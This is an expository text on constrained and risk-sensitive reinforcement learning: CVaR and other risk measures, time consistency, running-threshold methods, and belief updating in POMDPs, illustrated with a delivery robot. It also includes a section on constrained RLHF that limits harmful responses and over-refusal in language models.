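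### Limits on averages, probabilities and every trip

A limit can apply to the expected amount of something, to the probability of an event, or to every single trajectory. The first two can have the same effect. Suppose the customer limits the average number of steps beyond the tenth to 0.5. A blocked trip runs 10 steps over, so each bridge trip adds 1 on average, and $q$ is again at most 0.5. If a blocked trip took 30 steps, the two limits would allow different values of $q$.

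| Limit | 20-step blockage: $q$, expected steps | 30-step blockage: $q$, expected steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 3.8 | 1, 4.8 |
| Average lateness at most 0.5 steps | 0.5, 4.4 | 0.25, 4.95 |
| Chance of lateness at most 5% | 0.5, 4.4 | 0.5, 4.9 |
| No trip over 10 steps | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |

The limit on average lateness treats a 5% chance of being 10 steps late like a 0.5% chance of being 100 steps late. The limit on the chance of lateness ignores how late the parcel is. (A limit on CVaR, the average outcome in the worst cases, takes account of both, and the next section defines it.)

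A limit on a probability still fits the linear program, because a probability is the expected value of a cost that is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The state must contain enough information to tell when the event happens. It does in the delivery example, but in general the designer has to add the steps taken so far to the state. This is called *state augmentation*, and it can make the program much larger.

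When a limit must hold on every trajectory, randomisation no longer helps. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) explains why for limits that apply at each step. Mixing a safe action with an unsafe one brings the average at the current step within the limit, but if the agent plays the unsafe action, the violation reappears at the next step. Every action the policy might take must therefore be safe by itself. If the state records how much of each allowance is left, one can delete the unsafe actions and solve an ordinary problem with the rest.

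### Limiting harm in language models

The same choice arises in training language models to be helpful without assisting with dangerous requests. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied constrained reinforcement learning to this problem. Annotators judged which of two responses was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmful. They also labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers used these judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, in which zero separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

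"Safe RLHF" starts with the requirement that *every* response have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, the paper instead limits the expected cost, plus an adjustable margin, and trains the model Alpaca-7B by a primal-dual method in three rounds. Human evaluators found the model both more helpful and less harmful afterwards. The replacement weakens the guarantee considerably, because many harmless responses with strongly negative costs can offset a few very harmful ones in the average.

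Later work limits other quantities. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one successor that requires safety with high confidence and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) limits how often a behaviour occurs, using costs of 0 or 1.

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) applies limits on rates to Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that reads images and text. The model should assist with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of legitimate ones. A second open model estimated the probability that each response gave harmful help or refused. The training set contained 120 harmful requests that the original model had complied with only some of the time, and 200 harmless ones that looked risky. Training lasted 80 steps, and after each step, each limit's multiplier moved by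 half the difference between the estimated rate and the limit.

The obvious implementation failed for two reasons. The first involved the training algorithm, GRPO, which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt and divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. On a harmful request with estimated harm $p$, the penalised reward is $1 - (1+\lambda)p$. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor $1+\lambda$, so the multiplier $\lambda$ kept rising without affecting the model. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* had proposed fixing this by standardising the reward and the cost separately before weighting them.

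The second reason was that the scorer, though it ranked responses well, overestimated refusals. On harmless requests, its average estimate of the refusal probability was 0.18, when the true rate was 0.02. If the estimated rate exceeds the true one by $b$, a multiplier that settles at a positive value below its cap brings the true rate to $d - b$. Here $d - b$ was negative, which is impossible for a rate, so the multiplier for refusals kept climbing and training pushed the model away from refusing anything. Han corrected the estimates with a few hundred labelled responses and changed nothing else.

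| Training | Harmful responses to 1,037 adversarial prompts | Refusals of 100 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 17.1% | 3.0% |
| GRPO without limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| With limits, raw estimates | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| With limits, corrected estimates | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The trained rows are averages over three runs, and both rows with limits include the fix to GRPO. Harm was lower with the corrected limits than without limits in every run. A plain instruction to decline harmful requests, with no training, kept harm almost as low, at 5.0%, but the model then refused 25% of the harmless prompts.

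Han also compared limits with fixed weights, using a different scorer. With harm limits of 20%, 10% and 5%, measured harm was 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%. In the 10% run, the multiplier peaked at about 2 and ended at 1.42. A fixed weight of 2 did about as well as that limit, with 8.1% harm, but a fixed weight of 1.42 gave 12.0%, hardly better than no limit. It took the constrained run to find the weight of 2, and with the first scorer that weight was clearly worse than the corrected limit. These comparisons come from single runs of one small model. When Han repeated the 10% limit in three runs with the new scorer, it lowered harm by 5.7, 4.6 and 0.2 percentage points.

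For a language model, each prompt is a starting state, and the limit applies to the mix of prompts used in training. The model with corrected limits gave harmful help 12.8% of the time on HADES, a set of attacks that hide their intent in images and were not used in training. That rate is down from 28.9% without limits but above the designer's limit of 10%.

A limit on the final policy also does not restrict what the agent does while the multipliers are still rising. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy used during training to meet the harm limits, including those the algorithm runs only to gather information. The algorithm must meet these limits even though it can only estimate them from people's judgements.

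## How can an objective take risk into account?

A limit restricts one kind of bad outcome, but the agent still optimizes the average of everything else. A *risk measure* instead summarizes the whole distribution of a policy's return, or of its total cost, as one number, and the agent looks for the policy with the best number. Expected value is the simplest such measure, but it ignores how widely outcomes vary. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) compares two lotteries, one that pays 1,000 with probability 0.05 and one that always pays 50. Both pay 50 on average, yet most people choose the certain 50.

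### Four risk measures

Let $C$ be the total cost of a trip, so that lower scores are better. (For rewards the signs reverse, and the bad outcomes are the low ones.)

*Mean-variance* adds a penalty for spread to the average:

$$\mathbb{E}[C] + k\,\mathrm{Var}(C).$$

The bridge has a variance of $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 18^2 = 29.16$, so the road is better once $k$ exceeds about 0.041. However, variance also penalises outcomes that are better than average. A route that takes 1 step or 5 steps with equal probability is never slower than the road, but at $k = 1$ it scores $3 + 4 = 7$, which is worse than the road's 5.

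*Entropic risk* comes from an exponential utility function, which makes each further step of delay hurt more than the last:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta C}\big].$$

For a small coefficient $\beta$, this is close to $\mathbb{E}[C] + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}(C)$, but a long tail raises it above that approximation. The bridge scores 4.72 at $\beta = 0.05$ and 6.09 at $\beta = 0.1$. The road always scores 5, so the choice switches from the bridge to the road at a coefficient of about 0.062.

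A negative coefficient describes an agent that likes risk. The discounted arrival reward $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$ has such a coefficient, because $\gamma^T = e^{\beta T}$ with $\beta = \ln\gamma < 0$. This is why it could favour the bridge even when a 40-step blockage made the road quicker on average.

*Value at risk*, or VaR, is the smallest cost that a trip exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$:

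$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{c : P(C > c) \le \alpha\}.$$

For the bridge, VaR is 2 steps at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 20 at $\alpha = 0.05$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, it would still be 2 if a blocked trip took a thousand steps, because VaR doesn't depend on how long trips beyond the cut-off take.

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, does take account of it. It is the average cost in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, which one can write as an average of VaRs or as a minimum:

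$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(C)\,du = \min_\eta\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the minimum occurs at $\eta = \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)$. In the worst tenth of cases ($\alpha = 0.1$) the bridge is always blocked, so its CVaR is 20. Setting $\eta = 2$ in the formula gives the same value, $2 + 10 \times 0.1 \times 18 = 20$. For larger fractions the bridge's CVaR is $2 + 1.8/\alpha$, which falls below 5 when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.6 and equals the ordinary average at $\alpha = 1$.

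| Risk measure | Bridge | Road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance, $k = 0.02$ | 4.38 | 5 | Bridge |
| Mean-variance, $k = 0.1$ | 6.72 | 5 | Road |
| Entropic risk, $\beta = 0.05$ | 4.72 | 5 | Bridge |
| Entropic risk, $\beta = 0.1$ | 6.09 | 5 | Road |
| VaR, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 2 | 5 | Bridge |
| VaR, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 20 | 5 | Road |
| CVaR, worst 80% | 4.25 | 5 | Bridge |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 20 | 5 | Road |

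At $\alpha = 0.6$ both routes have a CVaR of 5. A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between them does worse, with a CVaR of 6, because the worst 60% of its trips include all the blocked ones and all those by road, but only a ninth of the quick ones. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) uses the general fact that the CVaR of a mixture is never better than the average of its components' CVaRs. An agent that only minimises CVaR therefore has no reason to randomise, unlike an agent with a limit on its expected cost.

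### Why the agent may need a memory

Suppose a fair coin toss gives an agent a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its score is its expected total reward minus 3 times the variance of that total. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.75. No policy that ignores the coin scores higher, even if it randomises. If the agent instead chooses 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, its total is always 1, so it scores 1. The best policy therefore depends on the coin's result, which an ordinary state would leave out because it doesn't affect the choices available afterwards.

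The example also shows *time inconsistency*, where a plan that is optimal at the start stops being optimal partway through. The traveller with a limit on variance had the same problem. Once the agent has seen a 1, taking another guarantees a total of 2, while its original plan gives 1. An agent that re-solves the problem at that point takes the second 1, but its behaviour scores only 0.75 when evaluated from the start.

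Here the agent that changes its plan may well be the better one, because always taking the 1 never gives a lower total than the original plan and gives a higher one half the time. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) describes a similar case with a limit on variance. The first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal probability and the second costs 10, so the variance of the total is 25. An agent with a lower limit switches to a policy that spends 20 in the second stage whenever the first cost 0. This brings the variance to zero because the total is always 20, but it wastes 10 units each time the first stage is free.

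A policy that does worse in every outcome never scores better under CVaR, but the best policy may still need memory. Suppose the delivery robot has an equal chance of reaching the depot on time or 4 steps late, and the objective is the average total over the worst half of trips.

| Route if on time | Route if late | CVaR, worst 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Road | 9.0 |
| Bridge | Bridge | 9.2 |
| Bridge | Road | 10.1 |
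| Road | Bridge | 7.8 |

The best policy takes the bridge when the robot is late and the road when it is on time. The late trips then make up exactly the worst half, so only their average matters, and the bridge has the lower average. A policy that depends only on the robot being at the depot can't do better than 9.

If a late robot re-solves the problem using the worst half of trips from that point on, the bridge scores $4 + 5.6 = 9.6$ and the road scores 9, so the robot switches to the road. This time the switch is harder to defend, because it raises the designer's CVaR objective from 7.8 to 9.

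### Static and nested risk

The designer can avoid such reversals by changing the objective. *Static* risk applies a risk measure $\rho$ once, to the total, while *nested* risk applies it again at every step to whatever lies ahead:

$$\text{static: } \rho(c_0 + c_1 + c_2 + \cdots), \qquad \text{nested: } c_0 + \rho\big(c_1 + \rho(c_2 + \cdots)\big).$$

Nested risk has a Bellman equation much like the ordinary one,

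$$V(s) = \min_a\big[c(s,a) + \gamma\,\rho(V(s'))\big],$$

where $\rho$ takes the place of the average over next states. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz prove, for a large family of risk measures that includes entropic risk and CVaR, that with $\gamma$ below 1 this equation has a single solution and that some optimal policy depends only on the current state. The agent never has cause to revise its plan, because the plan already anticipates how the agent will judge each later state.

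However, the nested CVaR does not describe the trip as a whole. In the late-start example, an agent that optimizes nested CVaR takes the road in both cases, so its worst-half average is 9 when 7.8 was possible. Repeated nesting also compounds caution. If a delivery crossed two bridges in succession, each with an independent 10% chance of being blocked, the static CVaR at 10% would be 23.8 steps. The nested CVaR would be 40, the length of a trip with both bridges blocked, which happens on one trip in a hundred. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that nested policies are harder to interpret and often too conservative, and studies static CVaR for that reason.

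The two versions agree if the measure has the *tower property*, meaning that computing $\rho$ after each possible intermediate event and then applying $\rho$ to the results gives $\rho$ of the total. Expected value has this property, and so does entropic risk without discounting, because the inner logarithm and the outer exponential cancel. VaR and CVaR lack it. In financial mathematics, a measure is *coherent* if it satisfies four conditions, one of which is that doubling every cost doubles the risk. Chow and Pavone report Alexander Shapiro's result that expected value and the worst case are the only coherent measures that are time-consistent. Entropic risk is not coherent, because doubling the costs can more than double it. A designer who wants static CVaR therefore has to give the agent some form of memory.

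### A running threshold for CVaR

In 2011 Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed that the memory can be a single number. Their method starts from the formula that writes CVaR as a minimum over $\eta$.

1. The designer wants the lowest CVaR over all policies. Minimising over policies and minimising over $\eta$ can happen in either order, so
$$\min_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\eta\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\min_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}.$$
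2. For a fixed $\eta$, the inner problem asks only for the lowest *expected* excess over a threshold. The excess depends on the total cost, so the agent adds the remaining allowance $z$ to its state. It starts with $z = \eta$ and subtracts each cost as it goes. With discounting, $z$ becomes $(z - c)/\gamma$, which puts the allowance on the scale of the next step.
3. On the pairs $(s, z)$ this is an ordinary MDP, which a Bellman equation solves for every $z$ at once.
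4. A one-dimensional search then finds the best $\eta$.

With a threshold of 5 in the late-start example, an on-time robot reaches the depot with an allowance of 5. It takes the road, which stays within the allowance, while the bridge would exceed it by 1.5 steps on average. A late robot has an allowance of only 1. It takes the bridge, which exceeds the allowance by $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 19 = 2.8$ steps on average, while the road would exceed it by 4. The average excess over both starts is 1.4, so the score is $5 + 1.4/0.5 = 7.8$, which is the optimum. A threshold of 4 gives 8.8 and a threshold of 9 gives 9. The robot should take the bridge when its allowance at the depot is below $3\tfrac{1}{3}$ steps and the road when it is between $3\tfrac{1}{3}$ and 20. At 20 or more, neither route can exceed the allowance.

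The agent is time-consistent in the larger state space, because a robot that is running late has no reason to change its plan if it remembers its allowance. The per-step reward now depends on the running total as well as the original state. A later section covers whether a reward that depends only on the original state could serve the same purpose.

### Tracking the risk level instead

The allowance is continuous and has no natural bounds, which many researchers considered impractical. An alternative popular since 2015 tracks a risk level between 0 and 1. It uses a second description of CVaR, in which an imaginary adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to $1/\alpha$, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. The adversary does the most damage by putting all the probability on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, so the resulting average is the CVaR.

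The adversary can also act step by step. If state $s$ has probability $p_s$ and the adversary raises or lowers it to $\zeta_s$, the risk level from $s$ onwards becomes $\alpha\zeta_s/p_s$. For a return $X$ to be maximised,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_\zeta \sum_s \zeta_s\, \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}(X \mid s).$$

In the late-start example, the adversary would put all the weight on late arrivals. This doubles their probability, so the risk level there rises from 0.5 to 1. At level 1 the robot minimises the ordinary average and takes the bridge, so the decomposition gives the right answer in this case.

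Hau and colleagues show that this is not guaranteed. The formula is correct for evaluating a policy fixed in advance. But to find the best policy, the method lets the agent choose its action at each state after the adversary has chosen $\zeta$. In the true problem, the agent commits to a policy first and the adversary responds. Swapping the order never lowers the computed value and can raise it above the true one.

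Their counterexample has two equally likely starting states and a risk level of 0.5. In the first state, the reward is always 10. In the second, the agent can choose a safe action with reward 0 or a gamble that gives 100 with probability 0.6 and $-50$ with probability 0.4. The gamble gives a CVaR of $-14$ and the safe action gives 0, so the best achievable value is 0. But the decomposition gives 4, because it lets the agent gamble when the adversary puts a lot of weight on the second state and take the safe action otherwise. A finer grid of risk levels cannot remove this error. The counterexample contradicts optimality claims in several earlier papers, and Hau and colleagues note that researchers had already applied the method to motion planning for automated vehicles.

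A second example, from a poster by Hau and colleagues, also produces a clearly wrong policy. The other state now gives a reward of 200, and the agent has three actions.

| Action | Rewards | CVaR of the whole problem, worst 50% |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $-600$ with probability 0.25, 600 with probability 0.75 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | Always 0 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | $-100$ or 400 with equal probability | 50 |

The best action is $a_3$. The decomposition promises a value of 100 and returns a policy that takes $a_2$, which achieves 0.

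Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the error to the risk level. The returned policy takes $a_2$ at levels up to 0.5 and $a_1$ above that. The method calculates that the level stays at 0.5, so the agent takes $a_2$ and gets 0. But then the worst half of all trajectories consists entirely of trajectories that visit this state, so the level there should have been 1, where the policy takes $a_1$. No assignment of risk levels fits both the policy's actions and its actual worst cases. Godbout and Durand prove that the method's value for a policy is correct exactly when a consistent assignment exists. One always exists for policies that ignore the risk level, which is why the method evaluates ordinary policies correctly.

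They also show that better optimisation could not achieve the original goal of computing one policy that is optimal for every starting risk level. In the same example, the best actions for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are $a_2$, $a_3$ and $a_1$ respectively. The risk level at the decision is 0.5 in all three cases, so a deterministic rule can choose only one of these actions.

VaR allows a correct decomposition over risk levels. Its formula takes a *maximum* over ways of dividing up the risk level, and the agent also maximises, so the two maximisations can be done in either order. Similarly, the running-threshold method is valid because both of its steps are minimisations.

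### Which objectives a running total can handle

The same running total works for many other objectives. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) calls it the agent's *stock*. The designer chooses its starting value $c_0$, and it changes by the rule $c_{t+1} = (c_t + r_{t+1})/\gamma$. For each pair of state and stock, the algorithms store the whole probability distribution of the future return, not just its average, and choose the actions that give the best distribution according to the objective.

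They identify two conditions under which this works in tasks of bounded length.

- *Indifference to mixtures*: if one set of distributions is at least as good as another from every starting state and stock, it must remain at least as good when the start is random.
- *Indifference to* $\gamma$: shrinking all returns by the factor $\gamma$ must not reverse a preference.

If either fails, there are problems in which choosing the best-looking action at each step gives a suboptimal policy. For discounted tasks that never end, the proofs also require the objective to change at a bounded rate as the distribution changes, a property called Lipschitz continuity. It is not known whether this exact condition is necessary, but something like it seems to be. In one example, the agent can collect a reward of 1 now or wait, and the objective is the probability that the return is above zero. The agent can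 wait any finite number of steps before collecting without lowering this probability, so an algorithm can choose to wait at every step and never collect the reward.

For an objective of the form $\mathbb{E}[f(c_0 + G)]$, mixtures are never a problem, and the shape of $f$ decides the rest:

| Objective | $f(x)$ | When the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | $x$ | Bounded length, or endless with discounting |
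| Expected shortfall below a target (used for CVaR) | $\min(x, 0)$ | Bounded length, or endless with discounting |
| Expected distance from a target | $-\lvert x\rvert$ | Bounded length, or endless with discounting |
| Squared distance from a target | $-x^2$ | Bounded length |
| Probability of beating a target | 1 if $x > 0$, otherwise 0 | Bounded length |
| Exponential utility | $-e^{-\beta x}$ | Bounded length without discounting |

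CVaR itself is not indifferent to mixtures, as the coin toss between two equally good routes showed. The algorithms can still optimise it through the expected shortfall, provided the designer searches for the right initial stock, which serves as the threshold $\eta$. Earlier work had found that, without a stock, methods of this kind can optimise only linear and exponential utilities.

Ávila Pires and colleagues also built a deep-learning agent, DηN, by feeding the stock into an existing Atari-playing neural network that predicts distributions of returns. It learned to optimise several of these objectives in small grid worlds. In Pong, a single trained agent could reach different target scores within a range, and the initial stock set the target. An ordinary reward would probably have required a separate agent for each target. The experiments show that a network can use the stock, but small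 grid worlds and one Atari game are a modest test of control over rare disasters.

### Learning CVaR policies from experience

Muni and colleagues address a practical weakness in the running-threshold method. In its original form, the agent gets no feedback until the end, when it receives a penalty for the total excess. The usual convergence guarantee also fails, because an agent can start with an arbitrarily large excess, which makes the correct values unbounded. The only bounded solution of the original Bellman equation is zero everywhere, so a learner that starts with a table of zeros, as most do, learns nothing.

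They fix both problems by charging the agent as it goes. In terms of rewards, the payment at each step is

$$\tilde r(s,z,a) = \min(z + r(s,a),\, 0) - \min(z, 0).$$

For a delivery with a threshold of 5, the first five steps carry no penalty and each later step carries a penalty of 1. This is potential shaping with $\min(z,0)$ as the potential, so it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. (Ávila Pires and colleagues give a general method for turning utilities into rewards, which produces the same rewards for the shortfall.) The new values are bounded, and the Bellman procedure is a contraction on all bounded tables.

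The allowance is continuous, so Muni and colleagues divide it into a grid and round up or down, which gives upper and lower bounds on the true CVaR. The effect of a reward on the allowance is known exactly, so their version of Q-learning can use each observed step to update its estimates for every allowance on the grid, as if the episode had begun with a different threshold. The estimates converge if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and reduces its step size at a suitable rate. One run yields a policy for every starting threshold, and a search over thresholds then finds the best one for each risk level, which is much of what the risk-level decomposition was supposed to provide.

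They tested the method on a simulated robot with unreliable steering that crosses rough terrain, with a penalty of 1 for each step and 10 for entering a crater. As the risk level fell from 1 to 0.01, the robot entered fewer craters, and between 0.6 and 0.5 it switched from a short corridor to a longer, safer route. Q-learning closely matched exact planning except near that switch, where its results varied more. At low risk levels, both achieved a better CVaR than a policy trained to optimize the average.

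All of these experiments used tables, not neural networks. The accuracy guarantee also weakens as $\gamma$ approaches 1 and as the fraction $\alpha$ of worst outcomes shrinks, which are the cases where a designer would most want it. The bound on the error is the grid spacing times $\gamma/\big((1-\gamma)\alpha\big)$, or 9,900 times the spacing for $\gamma = 0.99$ and the worst 1% of outcomes. Muni and colleagues describe another 2026 method, by Kim and Min, that learns two functions, one for the value of the tail and one for the probability of being in it. It works only for tasks of fixed length.

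A simpler approach is to learn the distribution of returns in each state and always choose the action with the best CVaR. Muni and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Lim and Malik that policies learned this way are optimal for neither static nor nested risk.

### How discounting changes an agent's caution

Exponential utility failed the condition on $\gamma$ because entropic risk depends on the size of the stakes. For a reward $X$ that arrives $t$ steps from now,

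$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta\gamma^t X}\big] = \gamma^t\Big(-\frac{1}{\beta\gamma^t}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-(\beta\gamma^t) X}\big]\Big).$$

The right-hand side is the discounted entropic score of $X$ with a smaller coefficient, $\beta\gamma^t$, so the agent is cautious about the near future but almost indifferent to risk in the distant future.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz illustrate this with Stratton Jaquette's 1976 example, in which an agent chooses between two gambles every two steps. The bold gamble pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, for an average of 2. The cautious one pays 1 with probability 0.9 or 5 with probability 0.1, for an average of 1.4. With $\gamma = 1/2$ and $\beta = 1$, the effective coefficient is 1 at the first choice, 1/4 at the second and 1/16 at the third. The cautious gamble scores higher only when the coefficient exceeds about 0.456.

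| Policy | Static entropic score |
|---|---|
| Always bold | 1.21 |
| Always cautious | 1.53 |
| Cautious once, then always bold | 1.64 |

So the best policy changes over time although the situation repeats exactly. The agent needs to know how much time has passed, but it doesn't need to remember its past rewards, because under exponential utility they only multiply the expected utility of every option by the same constant. If it restarts its clock at every choice, it plays cautiously forever. Nested entropic risk also leads to permanent caution, because it applies the full risk coefficient at every step. Jaquette proved that in a finite MDP, the best policy for the static objective eventually uses the same rule at every step.

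Designers rarely intend this fading caution. A robot might avoid a 10% chance of a blockage today but plan to accept the same chance next week, only because the discount factor gives next week's delays less weight. The designer may have included that factor only to make the computation easier.

### Limits on risk

A designer can also keep the average as the objective and limit a risk measure. Suppose the customer requires that the worst 10% of deliveries average at most 12.5 steps. If the robot takes the bridge with probability $q$, its CVaR at 10% is $20q + 5(1-q)$, so $q$ can be at most 0.5. If a blocked trip took 30 steps instead of 20, $q$ could be at most 0.3, whereas a limit on the chance of being late would still allow 0.5. Randomising helps here, though it never does when CVaR is the objective.

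These limits are inconsistent in the same way as the risk measures they use. Suppose someone else tosses a coin to choose the robot's route, and the limit is an average of 5.5 steps over the worst 60% of trips. The CVaR is 6 before the toss and 5 after it, whichever way the coin falls. The robot would have to reject the task before the toss, even though the task is certain to meet the limit afterwards. Chow and Pavone give a similar example and conclude that the problem affects more than one risk measure.

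Osogami and Morimura pointed out that using only time-consistent measures doesn't solve this. Chow and Pavone illustrate it with an example by Moshe Haviv, in which both the objective and the limit are plain expected values. A person wins a lottery with probability 0.1, then either squanders or saves, and wants the overall probability of bankruptcy to be at most 0.3.

| Outcome and choice | Satisfaction | Chance of bankruptcy |
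|---|---|---|
| Win, squander | 50 | 1 |
| Win, save | 30 | 0.05 |
| Lose, squander | 20 | 0.4 |
| Lose, save | 10 | 0.2 |

The best plan is to squander after a win and save after a loss. Its chance of bankruptcy is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$, which is under the limit of 0.3, and its average satisfaction is 14. But a winner who applies the limit again after the lottery cannot squander, because bankruptcy would be certain, and the average then drops to 12. Each expected value is consistent by itself, but reapplying the limit creates an inconsistency, as it did for the robot that rechecked its limit after tossing a coin.

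The remedy is once more to enlarge the state, this time with the amount of risk that the plan still allows. Let $d$ be the cost subject to the limit and $r$ the current allowance. At each step the agent chooses an action together with an allowance $r'(s')$ for every possible next state:

$$V(s,r) = \min_{a,\,r'}\Big\{c(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V(s', r'(s'))\big]\Big\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(s,a) + \rho\big(r'(s')\big) \le r.$$

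In the lottery, it can assign an allowance of 1 after a win and 0.2 after a loss, which averages 0.28. A winner who remembers the allowance squanders as planned. Chow and Pavone give saving in both cases as the solution, with a value of 12, but their own figures allow the better plan of squandering after a win. The equation applies only when the limit uses nested risk, so it does not cover a limit on the static CVaR of the whole trip.

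Solving for every possible allowance can take a lot of computation. Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, use nested coherent measures in both the objective and the limits, and look for policies that depend only on the current state. They handle the limits with Lagrange multipliers, as in the method for expected costs. This gives a nonconvex optimisation problem that generalises the linear program for ordinary constrained MDPs, and its solution gives a lower bound on the original problem's optimal value. They tested the method on a simulated rover navigating under CVaR and a related, entropy-based measure.

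## What should an agent optimise when it cannot see the state?

So far the delivery robot could not find out at the depot whether the bridge was blocked. Suppose it now has a camera on a mast. Raising the mast takes one extra step and shows for certain whether the bridge is clear. The robot's objective can still be to minimise the expected number of steps, but its policy can now depend on what the camera shows, and it has to decide whether that information is worth the extra step.

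A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, describes such problems. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it as an ordinary MDP with two additions: a set $\Omega$ of possible observations and a function $O(o \mid s', a)$ that gives the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The agent sees the observations but never the state. In the delivery example, the hidden part of the state is whether the bridge is clear.

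The simplest policy for an agent that cannot see the state reacts only to the latest observation. A robot using it in an office building would do the same thing in all corridors that look alike, and could go round in circles forever unless it acted partly at random. Another simple policy finds the most probable state and acts as if it were certain. If the bridge had a 10% chance of being blocked, a robot following this policy would treat it as clear and never raise its camera. To decide when to gather information, an agent has to keep track of how uncertain it is.

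### Updating a belief

The agent's *belief* $b$ gives a probability $b(s)$ for every state. After action $a$, the probability of having arrived in $s'$ is $\sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)$. Bayes' rule then weights each state by how well it explains the observation $o$:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s',a)\sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b,a)}.$$

The denominator is the sum of the numerator over all states $s'$, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

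Suppose the camera is right 90% of the time. Out of 100 trips, the bridge is blocked on 10, and the camera reports 9 of those blockages. It also wrongly reports a blockage on 9 of the 90 trips when the bridge is clear. A report of "blocked" therefore raises the robot's belief in a blockage from 0.1 to only 0.5, while a report of "clear" lowers it to about 0.012.

Not seeing the goal can also help an agent work out where it is. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a row of four squares in which the third from the west is the goal and the other three look identical. A robot starts in one of those three with equal probability and tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise takes it west. If it has not seen the goal after two attempts, it should assign a probability of 0.74 to being in the easternmost square, beyond the goal.

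### Why the belief is enough

An agent's history grows with every step, but its belief contains everything from that history that matters for the objective.

1. The expected reward of the next action is $\sum_s b(s) R(s,a)$, which depends on the history only through the belief.
2. The same is true of the probability of each next observation, $P(o \mid b,a)$.
3. The next belief follows from the current belief, the action and the observation.

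The first fact implies that the best achievable reward with one step left depends only on the belief. If this is true with $n$ steps left, the three facts imply that it is also true with $n+1$. In discounted tasks that never end, the contribution of rewards after step $n$ shrinks like $\gamma^n$, so the same conclusion holds.

The problem is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs. Its Bellman equation is

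$$V^*(b) = \max_a\Big[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\, V^*(b^{a,o})\Big],$$

where $b^{a,o}$ is the updated belief. Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this reward looks strange, since the agent seems to earn it just for believing that it is in a good state. But if the model is correct, the belief gives the true probabilities of the states given the history, so the agent cannot gain by deceiving itself. Averaged over histories, its reward in the belief MDP equals its reward in the original problem under every policy.

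This guarantee holds only if the model is correct. If a robot puts the chance of a blockage at 1% when the true chance is 10%, it will estimate that the bridge takes 2.18 steps on average, so it will skip the check and actually average 3.8 steps.

### When is checking worth a step?

Let $p$ be the robot's belief that the bridge is blocked, and let the camera be perfect again. Crossing without checking costs $2(1-p) + 20p = 2 + 18p$ steps on average, and the road costs 5. A robot that checks first spends one step, then takes the bridge if it is clear and the road if it is not, for an average of

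$$1 + 2(1-p) + 5p = 3 + 3p.$$

Checking beats the bridge when $p$ is above 1/15 and beats the road when $p$ is below 2/3.

| Chance of blockage | Bridge | Road | Check first | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.9 | 5 | 3.15 | Bridge |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 5 | 3.3 | Check first |
| 1/6 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | Check first |
| 0.5 | 11 | 5 | 4.5 | Check first |
| 0.8 | 16.4 | 5 | 5.4 | Road |

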